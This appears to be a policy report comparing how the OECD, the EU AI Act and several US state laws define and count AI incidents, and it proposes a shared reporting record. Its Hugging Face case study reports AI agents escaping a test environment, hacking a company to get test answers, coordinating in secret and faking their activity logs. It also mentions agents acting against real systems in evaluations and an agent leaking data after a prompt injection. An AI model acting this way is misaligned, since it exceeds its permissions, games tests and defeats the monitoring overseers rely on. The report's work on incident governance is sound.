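To count incidents in a sample of conversations, an AI provider needs a rule for which events qualify, and there are several competing rules. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main ones. Most official definitions require harm to have happened, while some independent databases also count events that could have caused it. The laws the paper examines define narrower terms, such as "serious incident" and "critical safety incident", and attach the duty to report to those, but none defines "incident" on its own.

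### The OECD and EU lists of harm

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of several listed harms. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "serious incident" with a similar list, but most of the Act's items are narrower.

| Harm to | OECD incident | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|
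| People | Any injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights |
| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

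Suppose an AI system that manages a city's electricity supply fails and cuts the power for six hours. The OECD definition counts this as an incident because it disrupts critical infrastructure. The EU definition counts it as a serious incident only if the disruption is irreversible, which a power cut rarely is, or if it leads to another harm on the list, such as a death. The EU's rights clause has no minimum severity, so on its wording alone, a single unlawful rejection by a recruitment system could qualify. An EU total might therefore include many discrimination cases and few power cuts, even if AI caused many of both.

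The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses. The EU's definition has no equivalent, so near misses do not have to be reported under the AI Act.

The OECD's definitions are meant as a common benchmark and do not oblige anyone to report. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is intended to align incident monitoring under the AI Act with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". But guidance cannot remove a word like "irreversible" from the Act.

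### Two reporting duties in the EU

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, and some that are part of regulated products. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report once it has established that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law. These periods can also start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident.

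National authorities must immediately pass each report to the European Commission, so Article 73 creates a federated reporting system much like those for medicines and aviation. But if the AI system is a medical device, or its provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. If a high-risk diagnostic system misses a tumour and the patient dies, the report goes to the medical device system instead. A country that collected all AI incidents in one place would therefore seem to have far more dangerous medical AI than the EU, even if its hospitals used the same software.

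Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (those capable enough to cause large-scale harm) to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act does not specify a number of days.

A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail for providers that sign it. Its incident commitments cover a model's whole life, including the time before release. The Code mentions near misses three times, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). For example, providers must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to revise their safety frameworks because of them. This makes providers more likely to keep records of near misses but does not oblige them to send those records to EU regulators.

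The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is hard to say whether that date still stands. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not Article 73 itself. Under the Act's amended *Article 113*, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed sensitive purposes. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2027 or 2028 for high-risk systems in general. The duty is therefore formally in force, but arguably no systems are subject to it yet.

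Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, instead says that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers. That is difficult to reconcile with the postponement, because a provider has no duty to report on a high-risk system until the rule that makes it high-risk applies. Some manufacturers might still report as a precaution, while others wait until 2028.

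The guidance that might settle such questions is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) announced a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November. No final version appears to have followed. The draft covers only Article 73, so it would not help a provider decide whether Article 55 requires it to report an event.

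### One definition in three American states

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
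- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this law, a catastrophe means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause covers events that have not harmed anyone. If thieves steal the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft, although the thieves could use the model for years afterwards.

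According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. An earlier version of the New York law instead tied reporting to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for both later laws.

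New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires a report within 72 hours. The table compares this requirement with those in California and the EU.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in graver cases | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see above |
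| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

In California, the limit falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then inform an appropriate authority, such as the police.

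The three states give nearly the same events the same legal status, which countries have not managed to do for drug reactions. Their totals could still differ, because each state's officials will decide for themselves what counts as deceptive or catastrophic. The totals also shouldn't be added together, because the same few companies will report to all three states, and one incident could produce three American reports and a fourth in the EU.

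California has another source of information on events below the threshold. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A summary might mention a near miss, but nobody could count near misses from these summaries because they aren't records of incidents.

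### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have to regulate general-purpose models that companies build in other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that are influential in AI but do not host a frontier developer. It records which of them had provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting as of 30 July 2026, and notes where these were missing.

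Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of these areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. However, only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The precise definitions are mostly in non-binding guidance and strategy papers.

Duties to report incidents mostly come from older rules written for other purposes. They fall on organisations that use AI, such as supervised firms and online platforms, and rarely on the model's developer. A bank whose chatbot fails might therefore report to a financial regulator, while a hospital using the same model reports to a health authority. Neither authority would necessarily learn that the other had a similar case. Medicine had a similar problem before countries pooled their reports, but AI reports are divided by sector as well as by country.

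The survey also found gaps that an earlier comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act had identified. The jurisdictions do not require reports of near misses, and they have no way to escalate a case on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. They also have no mechanism for combining related incidents that are individually below the threshold. Suppose a model gives slightly wrong tax advice to 50,000 people in five countries, and each loses €100. No single loss is serious, but the total is €5 million. Drug regulators pool reports to find patterns of this kind.

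Schwab and colleagues point out that the lack of a local frontier developer cannot explain the missing mechanisms, since California has several such developers and its law has the same gaps. A likelier explanation is that legislators everywhere have written their laws with a single grave accident in mind. That approach suits aviation, where one crash can kill hundreds of people, better than a product that millions of people use for small tasks.

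### Databases that collect cases from the news

Public databases can collect incidents without reports from providers. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, also accept submissions from the public. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

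The databases define incidents more broadly than the laws do. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, nobody has to prove that the AI system was to blame, which makes the entries similar to the suspected reactions in VigiBase. AIAAIC includes events that cause or could cause harm, but only if they become public, so a failure that a company keeps secret falls outside its definition rather than counting as an unreported incident.

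In practice, all three databases record only publicised incidents, and publicity varies by country and language. A journalist or volunteer has to learn of an event, recognise the role of AI and write about it in a source the database covers. As with drug reactions, the losses at each step multiply. Journalists in one country might cover 20 of every 100 incidents, with 18 of those stories reaching the database. Journalists in another might cover 5 of every 100, with only one story reaching the database because it covers fewer sources in the local language. If both countries had the same number of incidents, the first would appear 18 times as dangerous.

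News-based collection probably has a similar effect within countries. A famous company's chatbot is more newsworthy than a local firm's benefits software, even if the software harms more people. Volunteers could correct some of this by submitting cases from neglected countries, but a few active contributors could create a new imbalance by concentrating on one country.

It can be unclear which country an AI incident belongs to. In 2026, agents from OpenAI took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send one another messages. A database might file this under the United States, where the provider is based, or under Germany, where the affected website is. Sorting by the provider's country would give the United States a large share of the world's incidents because many of the most popular systems come from there. Sorting by where the harm occurred would be better for comparing how safely countries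 use AI.

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Schwab and colleagues treat such figures as incomplete but indicative of a rising pattern. But like Safety Gate's record total, they cannot show by themselves whether the risk has grown. Sorting the entries by type would help only partly. The database hosts several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

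### The Hugging Face intrusion under each definition

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Without being told to, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test.

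According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the intrusion "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). It is less clear whether it meets the legal definitions of an incident.

| Definition | Met? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
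| OECD incident | Yes | Any harm to property is enough |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Alleged harm to property is enough |
| AIAAIC | Yes | The disruption became public |
| EU, Article 73 | No | The event came before the duty applied, and did not involve a high-risk system on the market |
| EU, Article 55 | Disputed | Whether the harm was serious, and whether the duty covers internal tests |
| SB 53, clauses on stolen weights, catastrophe and loss of control | No | No death or injury, and limited financial damage |
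| SB 53, deception clause | Disputed | Whether the agents deceived OpenAI and showed increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Not in force | Would depend on the same clauses as SB 53 |

The loss-of-control clause requires an injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents for a time, in the ordinary sense of the words, but nobody was hurt, so the clause does not apply.

The evidence relevant to SB 53's deception clause changed after July, when Arnold and Llerena thought that the event might meet some of the clause's conditions but that it was far less clear that it met them all. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts did not reveal whether they had tried to hide it. They may just have used every available means to solve the task. The event took place during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking in a closed environment,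 not to elicit an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy because the damage was limited and far short of mass injury.

A rule with several uncertain conditions is hard to meet even when each condition is fairly likely. If an official gave each of three independent conditions a 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

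On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month, researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and another research centre published an investigation that found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board, some 700 had joined the attack and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, so the condition about deception seems considerably easier to meet than when the official spoke. Whether the hack met the condition about catastrophic risk remains open. The coordination of hundreds of agents is some evidence of increased risk, but linking a break-in at one company to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage requires further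 argument.

Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot decide whether a model was deceptive or dangerous without the detailed information a report is meant to provide. They would base the threshold on whether an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet all three criteria. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not supposed to cover every security breach at an AI company. This is a reasonable aim, but a threshold could exclude breaches that reveal little about AI, such as a stolen laptop, and still cover agents that escape from a test and attack another company.

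OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general sued the company, arguing that its poor security practices had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The lawsuit concerns an event that the state's emergency office did not consider serious enough for a mandatory report.

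Article 55 of the EU AI Act had been in force for almost a year when the intrusion happened. No one died, and Hugging Face shut down the break-in, so it hardly counts as an irreversible disruption. The case for a report therefore rests mainly on serious harm to property, and might also rest on fundamental rights if the agents gained access to personal data in breach of EU law. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the event was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that Article 55's reporting duty relates to market access. A provider could argue that an unreleased model falls outside the duty, however much damage it does. That argument would be weaker for any model already on the market when it took part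 in the test.

A rule that covers AI models only once they are on sale may miss some of the most informative incidents, because companies often test their strongest models before release and with fewer safeguards. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten evaluation runs where agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

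The definitions would produce more widely differing results if the agents had reached the internet but Hugging Face's defences had kept them out. The AI Incident Database could still record this as a "near harm event", and the OECD would classify it as a hazard. OpenAI would have no duty to report it under the AI Act, and would have to report it in California only if the deception clause applied.

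The event is also difficult to count. One test led to hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face, and one account adds four other platforms, so it could be one incident or five. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries that appear to concern it, so anyone who counted entries instead of events would get at least three incidents. The entries also give different reasons for including it. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) treats the attack as a disruption of infrastructure. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) covers the four additional platforms. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) adds an investigation by Alabama and cites harm to property. AI software writes these explanations, and they do not represent the OECD's official views.

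### Whether anyone formally reported it

OpenAI told the European Commission about the intrusion, but there is no public confirmation that it filed a formal report. On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The official added that the Commission would see whether to follow up "more formally", which suggests that these were briefings rather than formal reports. California did not expect a report because it considered the event to be below the threshold.

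According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission has confirmed that it received a formal report on the event. It did not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. Hennis doubts that the event was a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a dormant wiki filling up with messages is far from serious harm to property. Yet the EU has no confirmed report of another event that looks more serious.

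The wiki report may show that OpenAI was being cautious. Under the Code of Practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the company was already under close scrutiny. Either way, a count of formal reports from 2026 would partly measure how providers chose to communicate with EU regulators.

Deadlines would have been hard to enforce too, because it is unclear what date they should have been counted from. If OpenAI had first become aware of a reportable incident on 21 July, the day it announced its role, a 72-hour limit would have ended on 24 July and a 15-day limit on 5 August. But OpenAI must have known at least slightly before then, and Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity in May. A regulator might count from the first strange log entry, from the discovery of the break-in or from when the company understood that its own agents were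 responsible.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU had been affected. California's records may be no more complete. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If California had no reports, that would therefore be as hard to interpret as Greece's lack of product alerts. It could mean that no critical safety incident had occurred, that developers had not recognised one, or that they had decided not to report it.

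## A common record for AI incidents

Officials in different countries may never agree on whether an event like the Hugging Face intrusion was a serious incident. They could still compare such events, as with medicines and products, if every report contained the same basic facts. Several organisations have proposed forms for reporting AI incidents, but these leave out some of the facts needed to compare them.

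### What the proposed forms contain

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's form, which has 29 criteria. The European Commission has a draft template for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It published the second in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists components for a mandatory reporting system. Sidhu and colleagues compare these forms and add their own template for initial and follow-up reports.

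| | OECD | European Commission | Dixon and Frase | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | First known occurrence | Start, detection and end | Start and end | Start, detection and end |
| System | Name, version, developer or deployer, task, autonomy | EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | Documents describing the system, model and data | Model name and version, intended and actual use, configuration |
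| Cause | Six kinds of link between system and incident | What went wrong and the likely cause | Technical and other factors | Eight kinds of factor, or "unknown" |
| Harm | Type, severity, groups affected | Main types, effects on users | Seven types, seven severity factors | Types, numbers of users and non-users, economic damage |
| Uncertainty | No field | Definitive cause can wait for the final report | No field | "Known", "estimated" or "unknown" for dates and numbers |

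The Commission column follows Sidhu and colleagues' description. They cite the template for general-purpose models but appear to describe the one for high-risk systems, since their description includes batch numbers and an EU database number.

Only seven of the OECD's criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, the system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer and the system's name and version are optional. A report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice could therefore be valid without stating which chatbot it was, or when and where the incident happened. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and a witness may well not know the version. But it would be better to make these fields mandatory and accept "unknown" as an answer, because analysts could then tell whether the person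 reporting did not know the answer or had skipped the question.

The way the OECD chose its criteria may explain why exposure is missing. Perset and colleagues collected 88 candidate criteria from four existing frameworks, including two AI incident databases. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the frameworks and added 19 others. News stories rarely mention how often people used a system without harm, so databases that rely on them were unlikely to have a field for it. The closest criterion is "breadth of deployment", whose options range from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. Dixon and Frase include the size of the exposed population, which is more useful but does not show how often those people used the system.

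Sidhu and colleagues' form has no field for the country where the harm occurred. None of the forms, except possibly the Commission's, has a field for how the incident was discovered. This matters because different methods find different incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A country whose providers rely on automated monitoring may miss many incidents that users elsewhere would report.

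Similar fields can also have different meanings. The Commission does not define the end date of an incident, which could be the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues use the day the system returned to normal. If a provider corrects a model on 20 May and a patient leaves hospital on 2 June, two countries could record durations for the same incident that differ by 13 days.

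The Commission's focus on users could exclude harm to a patient whose doctor uses a faulty diagnostic tool, since the user is the doctor. Near misses are also treated differently. The OECD lets people choose "hazard" as the severity, whereas Dixon and Frase separate near misses from hazards. A self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction is a near miss, because something happened and only luck prevented a crash. A hazard is an unsafe condition that has not yet led to any event. Dixon and Frase would require reports of near misses but keep hazard reporting voluntary.

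### A shared form for banks

Financial regulators have already designed a shared form with national options. *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025), published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, covers cyberattacks and other operational failures at financial firms. It defines 87 items, 39 of them optional, but sets no common reporting threshold or deadline. Firms do not have to supply everything while they are still dealing with the incident. According to an unofficial guide, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange*, an initial report has 19 essential items, an intermediate one has 33 and the final one has 48.

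Several of FIRE's features would suit AI incident reporting. A firm can send one report to several authorities and state which rule triggered the report to each. The firm rates the incident's severity on its own scale and on a standard six-level scale from "nil" to "extreme". It also gives the incident a number that stays the same for every authority. In Sidhu and colleagues' template, the receiving body assigns the number, so an incident reported in two countries would have two numbers.

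FIRE also has fields for the number of users affected and their percentage of all users. If 50,000 affected customers make up 25% of the total, the service has 200,000 customers. Analysts can use these fields to calculate the exposure at firms that had an incident, but not at firms that had none.

The optional items are the main weakness. In comments on the draft, GFMA (2024), a trade association for financial firms, warned that countries with light requirements might make optional items mandatory, which could preserve or even widen national differences. If two countries each adopted 20 of the 39 optional items at random, they would have only about ten in common (20 × 20 / 39). In practice they would probably favour the same popular items and overlap more.

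The FSB (2025) responded to the consultation by reducing the number of items. To align fully with FIRE, an authority must include all 48 essential items and may not add its own, but authorities are free to adopt only part of the format, or none of it. The FSB plans to review experience with FIRE at a workshop in 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the reports will be comparable. But FIRE's development shows that authorities and firms from many countries can agree on what information a report should contain without first agreeing on which incidents must be reported.

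### A layered record

A record for AI could go further and separate facts from legal categories. This design combines the proposals above with practice in medicine and aviation, and nobody has tested it. Every report would contain a small set of mandatory facts, from which each country would derive its own legal labels. Authorities could add optional modules for particular kinds of system.

The table fills in the core for an invented case. A new version of a model wrongly tells people to take a once-weekly drug every day. A woman in France follows this advice from a chatbot and becomes seriously ill.

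| Core field | Comparison it permits | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Report, event and fault numbers | Totals in each of these units | Report 2 on event 1, fault 1 |
| Reporter's role | Reporting habits of providers, deployers and others | Hospital doctor |
| Start, detection and correction dates | Trends and delays | 3, 12 and 20 May |
| How someone detected it | Incidents found by similar means | Blood test |
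| Country of the harm | Countries | France |
| Model and version | Updates, and products that share a model | Model M, version 4.2 |
| Product and deployment | Similar uses | Consumer chatbot, no professional check |
| Exposure | Incidents per use | 40,000 answers about the drug in France, 1–20 May |
| What the system did | Old and new reports under new categories | Recommended a daily dose of a weekly drug |
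| Actual harm | Events above a chosen severity | One person, nine days in hospital |
| Possible harm | Near misses with similar potential | Death |
| Suspected cause | Faults that recur | Model confuses weekly and daily doses |
| Confidence in each entry | Results with and without doubtful entries | Cause estimated, other entries known |

Actual and possible harm need separate fields because the same mistake can have different outcomes. If a pharmacist had noticed the wrong dose, the woman would have suffered no harm, but the possible harm would still have been death. With separate fields, analysts studying dangerous advice could include both events, while those counting injuries could leave out the near miss.

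The doctor who files the report will not know how many people asked the chatbot about the drug. The provider could send exposure figures separately each month for every version, product and country, and analysts could match them to the reports. The figures would include months without incidents, which analysts need to calculate a rate. The doctor may not know the version either, but the provider could usually find it from the date and add it in a follow-up report.

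A legal label would name the rule and its date and state whether the facts meet the rule, do not meet it or need a legal decision. Some rules are easy to apply automatically, such as the EU's rules on IT incidents at financial firms, which have thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours or two member states. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is harder to apply this way because it includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that somebody would first have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what breaches each one and find signs of a breach in developers' data. Until then, an official would need to decide many rights cases.

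Optional modules would hold details that matter only for some systems. A medical module could contain the drug and reaction codes used in VigiBase, so that drug regulators could find the French case too. For AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. The paper divides causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. Poor filtering of the agent's inputs is a system factor, and the malicious page is a contextual one. The agent also made a cognitive error if it mistook the page's instructions for the user's. Investigators need logs to tell these causes apart, but logs can contain private information, so it makes more sense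 to keep them available to investigators than to put them in every report.

### One fault in three products and four countries

The same model also runs inside a pharmacy app and a hospital assistant. In this example, an event is one wrong answer that harmed somebody or nearly did.

| Product | Country | Answers about the drug | Reports | Events | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | France | 40,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
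| Chatbot | Germany | 20,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pharmacy app | Germany | 100,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pharmacy app | Japan | 50,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hospital assistant | United States | 2,000 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 212,000 | 13 | 7 | 6 |

The 13 reports cover seven events, which all involve one fault. Germany and the United States have four reports each, but Germany's cover three events and those from the United States cover only one, in which a ward gave three patients the wrong dose. Unlike events, faults cannot be added up across countries. Each of the four countries has the same fault, so adding their counts would give four faults instead of one.

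Dividing by exposure gives five events per 100,000 answers in France and 2.5 in Germany, so Germany seems twice as safe. Yet the chatbot has five per 100,000 in both countries. Germany's overall figure is lower because most of its answers come from the pharmacy app, which has two per 100,000, perhaps because pharmacists catch some of the mistakes. Without the product field, analysts would attribute to the countries a difference that comes from the products. (A real comparison would need far more events.)

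At first, nobody would know that the 13 reports concern the same fault. They come from users, hospitals and several companies, and the products have different names. FIRE's incident numbers would not connect them either, because each firm issues its own. The same model and version would give analysts a reason to compare the reports, but they could not yet be sure the fault was the same, since the pharmacy app's own instructions might have caused its errors. Once the provider had reproduced the mistake in all three products, an international body could give the reports a common fault number.

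Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count the harm when one model fails across many deployments. If the report, the event and the fault each have a separate number, nobody has to settle on one way of counting.

Two legal thresholds can also apply to the same facts if the provider is subject to both California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

| What happened | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
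|---|---|---|
| Nine days in hospital, France | Yes | No |
| One day of nausea, Germany | No | No |
| One death, Japan | Needs a decision | No |
| Three patients in intensive care, United States | Needs a decision | No |
| Three near misses, France and Germany | No | No |

The cases in Japan and the United States are severe enough to meet the EU's definition, but it is unclear from the definition whether harm outside the EU counts. The EU total is therefore between one and three. California's total is zero because the model deceived nobody, the developer kept control of it and far fewer than 50 people were hurt. The totals differ because the laws define incidents differently, so comparing them does not show how safe the model is.

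If the wrong advice had seriously injured 60 people, 20 through each of the three products, the injuries would exceed California's limit only when counted together. Gomez and colleagues note that the law refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining related ones. With a fault number, an official could at least see that the injuries might count as one incident.

### Outdated categories and disagreeing coders

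AI categories are likely to become outdated quickly. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Frequent revision could create false trends, as it can with MedDRA. The core avoids much of this problem because a date, a country and a hospital stay do not depend on the technology. Lists of tasks and model types could go in the modules. When a list changed, coders could reclassify old reports using the core's plain description of what the system did.

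Even the core fields could become outdated. The "model and version" field works only if one identifiable model produced the answer. Some products may switch between several models, or providers may update a model without changing its name. Investigators would then need the exact time of the event and the provider's records to find out which model and version was running.

A more serious objection is that reasonable coders disagree about how to classify the same incident. The OECD's list of links between AI systems and incidents gives an example of overreliance in which a doctor accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool. But the list also defines a direct cause as a malfunction or an erroneous output, which fits the same case. The form allows both answers, so some coders will select both and others only one. It also combines overreliance and intentional misuse in a single option,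 which groups the doctor's mistake with something as different as illegal spying by the police.

As with drug reactions, differences in how countries code incidents could be mistaken for differences in the incidents themselves. Coders in several countries could measure this effect by classifying the same set of reports each year. Recording how sure coders are of each label would also help. One of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies, which classifies systems by their goals, methods and failures, already marks each label as "known" or "potential".

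Coding also takes time, which is another reason to keep the mandatory part of the record short. CSET's harm taxonomy for the same database has 70 criteria, and volunteers or staff had applied it to only 214 incidents by the time *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) was published.

The objection that one taxonomy cannot cover both causes and harms is right. FIRE's designers found that existing lists of incident types often mixed the two. "Phishing", for example, describes how an attacker got in, while "data breach" describes what happened. FIRE therefore has separate fields for the cause, the event and its impact, and firms can mark each cause as root or contributing. In the dosing case, the cause is the model's confusion of weekly and daily doses, the event is the wrong advice and the harm is poisoning.

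Several AI taxonomies already cover either harm or its causes. CSET's harm taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* lists six mechanisms, some intentional, such as misuse, and others unintentional, such as AI failures. The MIT AI Risk Repository has one taxonomy for causes, which covers who or what caused the risk, whether it was intentional and when it arose, and another with seven risk domains. If incident records had separate fields for cause and harm, analysts could find out what share of injuries comes from misuse and what share from faulty models, and compare those shares between countries. Sidhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that several taxonomies do less damage than several legal definitions, because a database can use many taxonomies at once.

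### When to involve other countries

Some incidents call for international action long before anyone has enough reports for statistics. In April 2026, Gomez and colleagues proposed common thresholds for deciding which ones. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Whether AI helped cause the incident, and how certain this is.
2. Whether existing law excludes it, as it may for military systems.
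3. Whether a model helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody took its weights, or its developer lost control of it.
4. Whether earlier incidents had the same root cause, in which case the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe it was on a five-level scale.
6. Whether containing it requires several countries to cooperate.
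7. Whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. Whether a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

Any event that meets the third criterion leads to escalation, in which countries coordinate a response, even if nobody has been hurt. This is modelled on the WHO's rule that countries must report a single case of smallpox. The theft of model weights would therefore lead to an international response, although California's law might not require a report. Other incidents are escalated if they reach severity level 4 or 5 and cross borders. Less severe cross-border incidents and revealing near misses lead to an alert, so that countries can share information or offer help. The assessor discards the rest.

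In the dosing case, the assessor would treat the seven events as one cluster because they share a fault number. Since the cluster spans four countries, it would be escalated at level 4 and lead to an alert at lower levels. If four national assessors judged the events separately, each might see only a local mistake.

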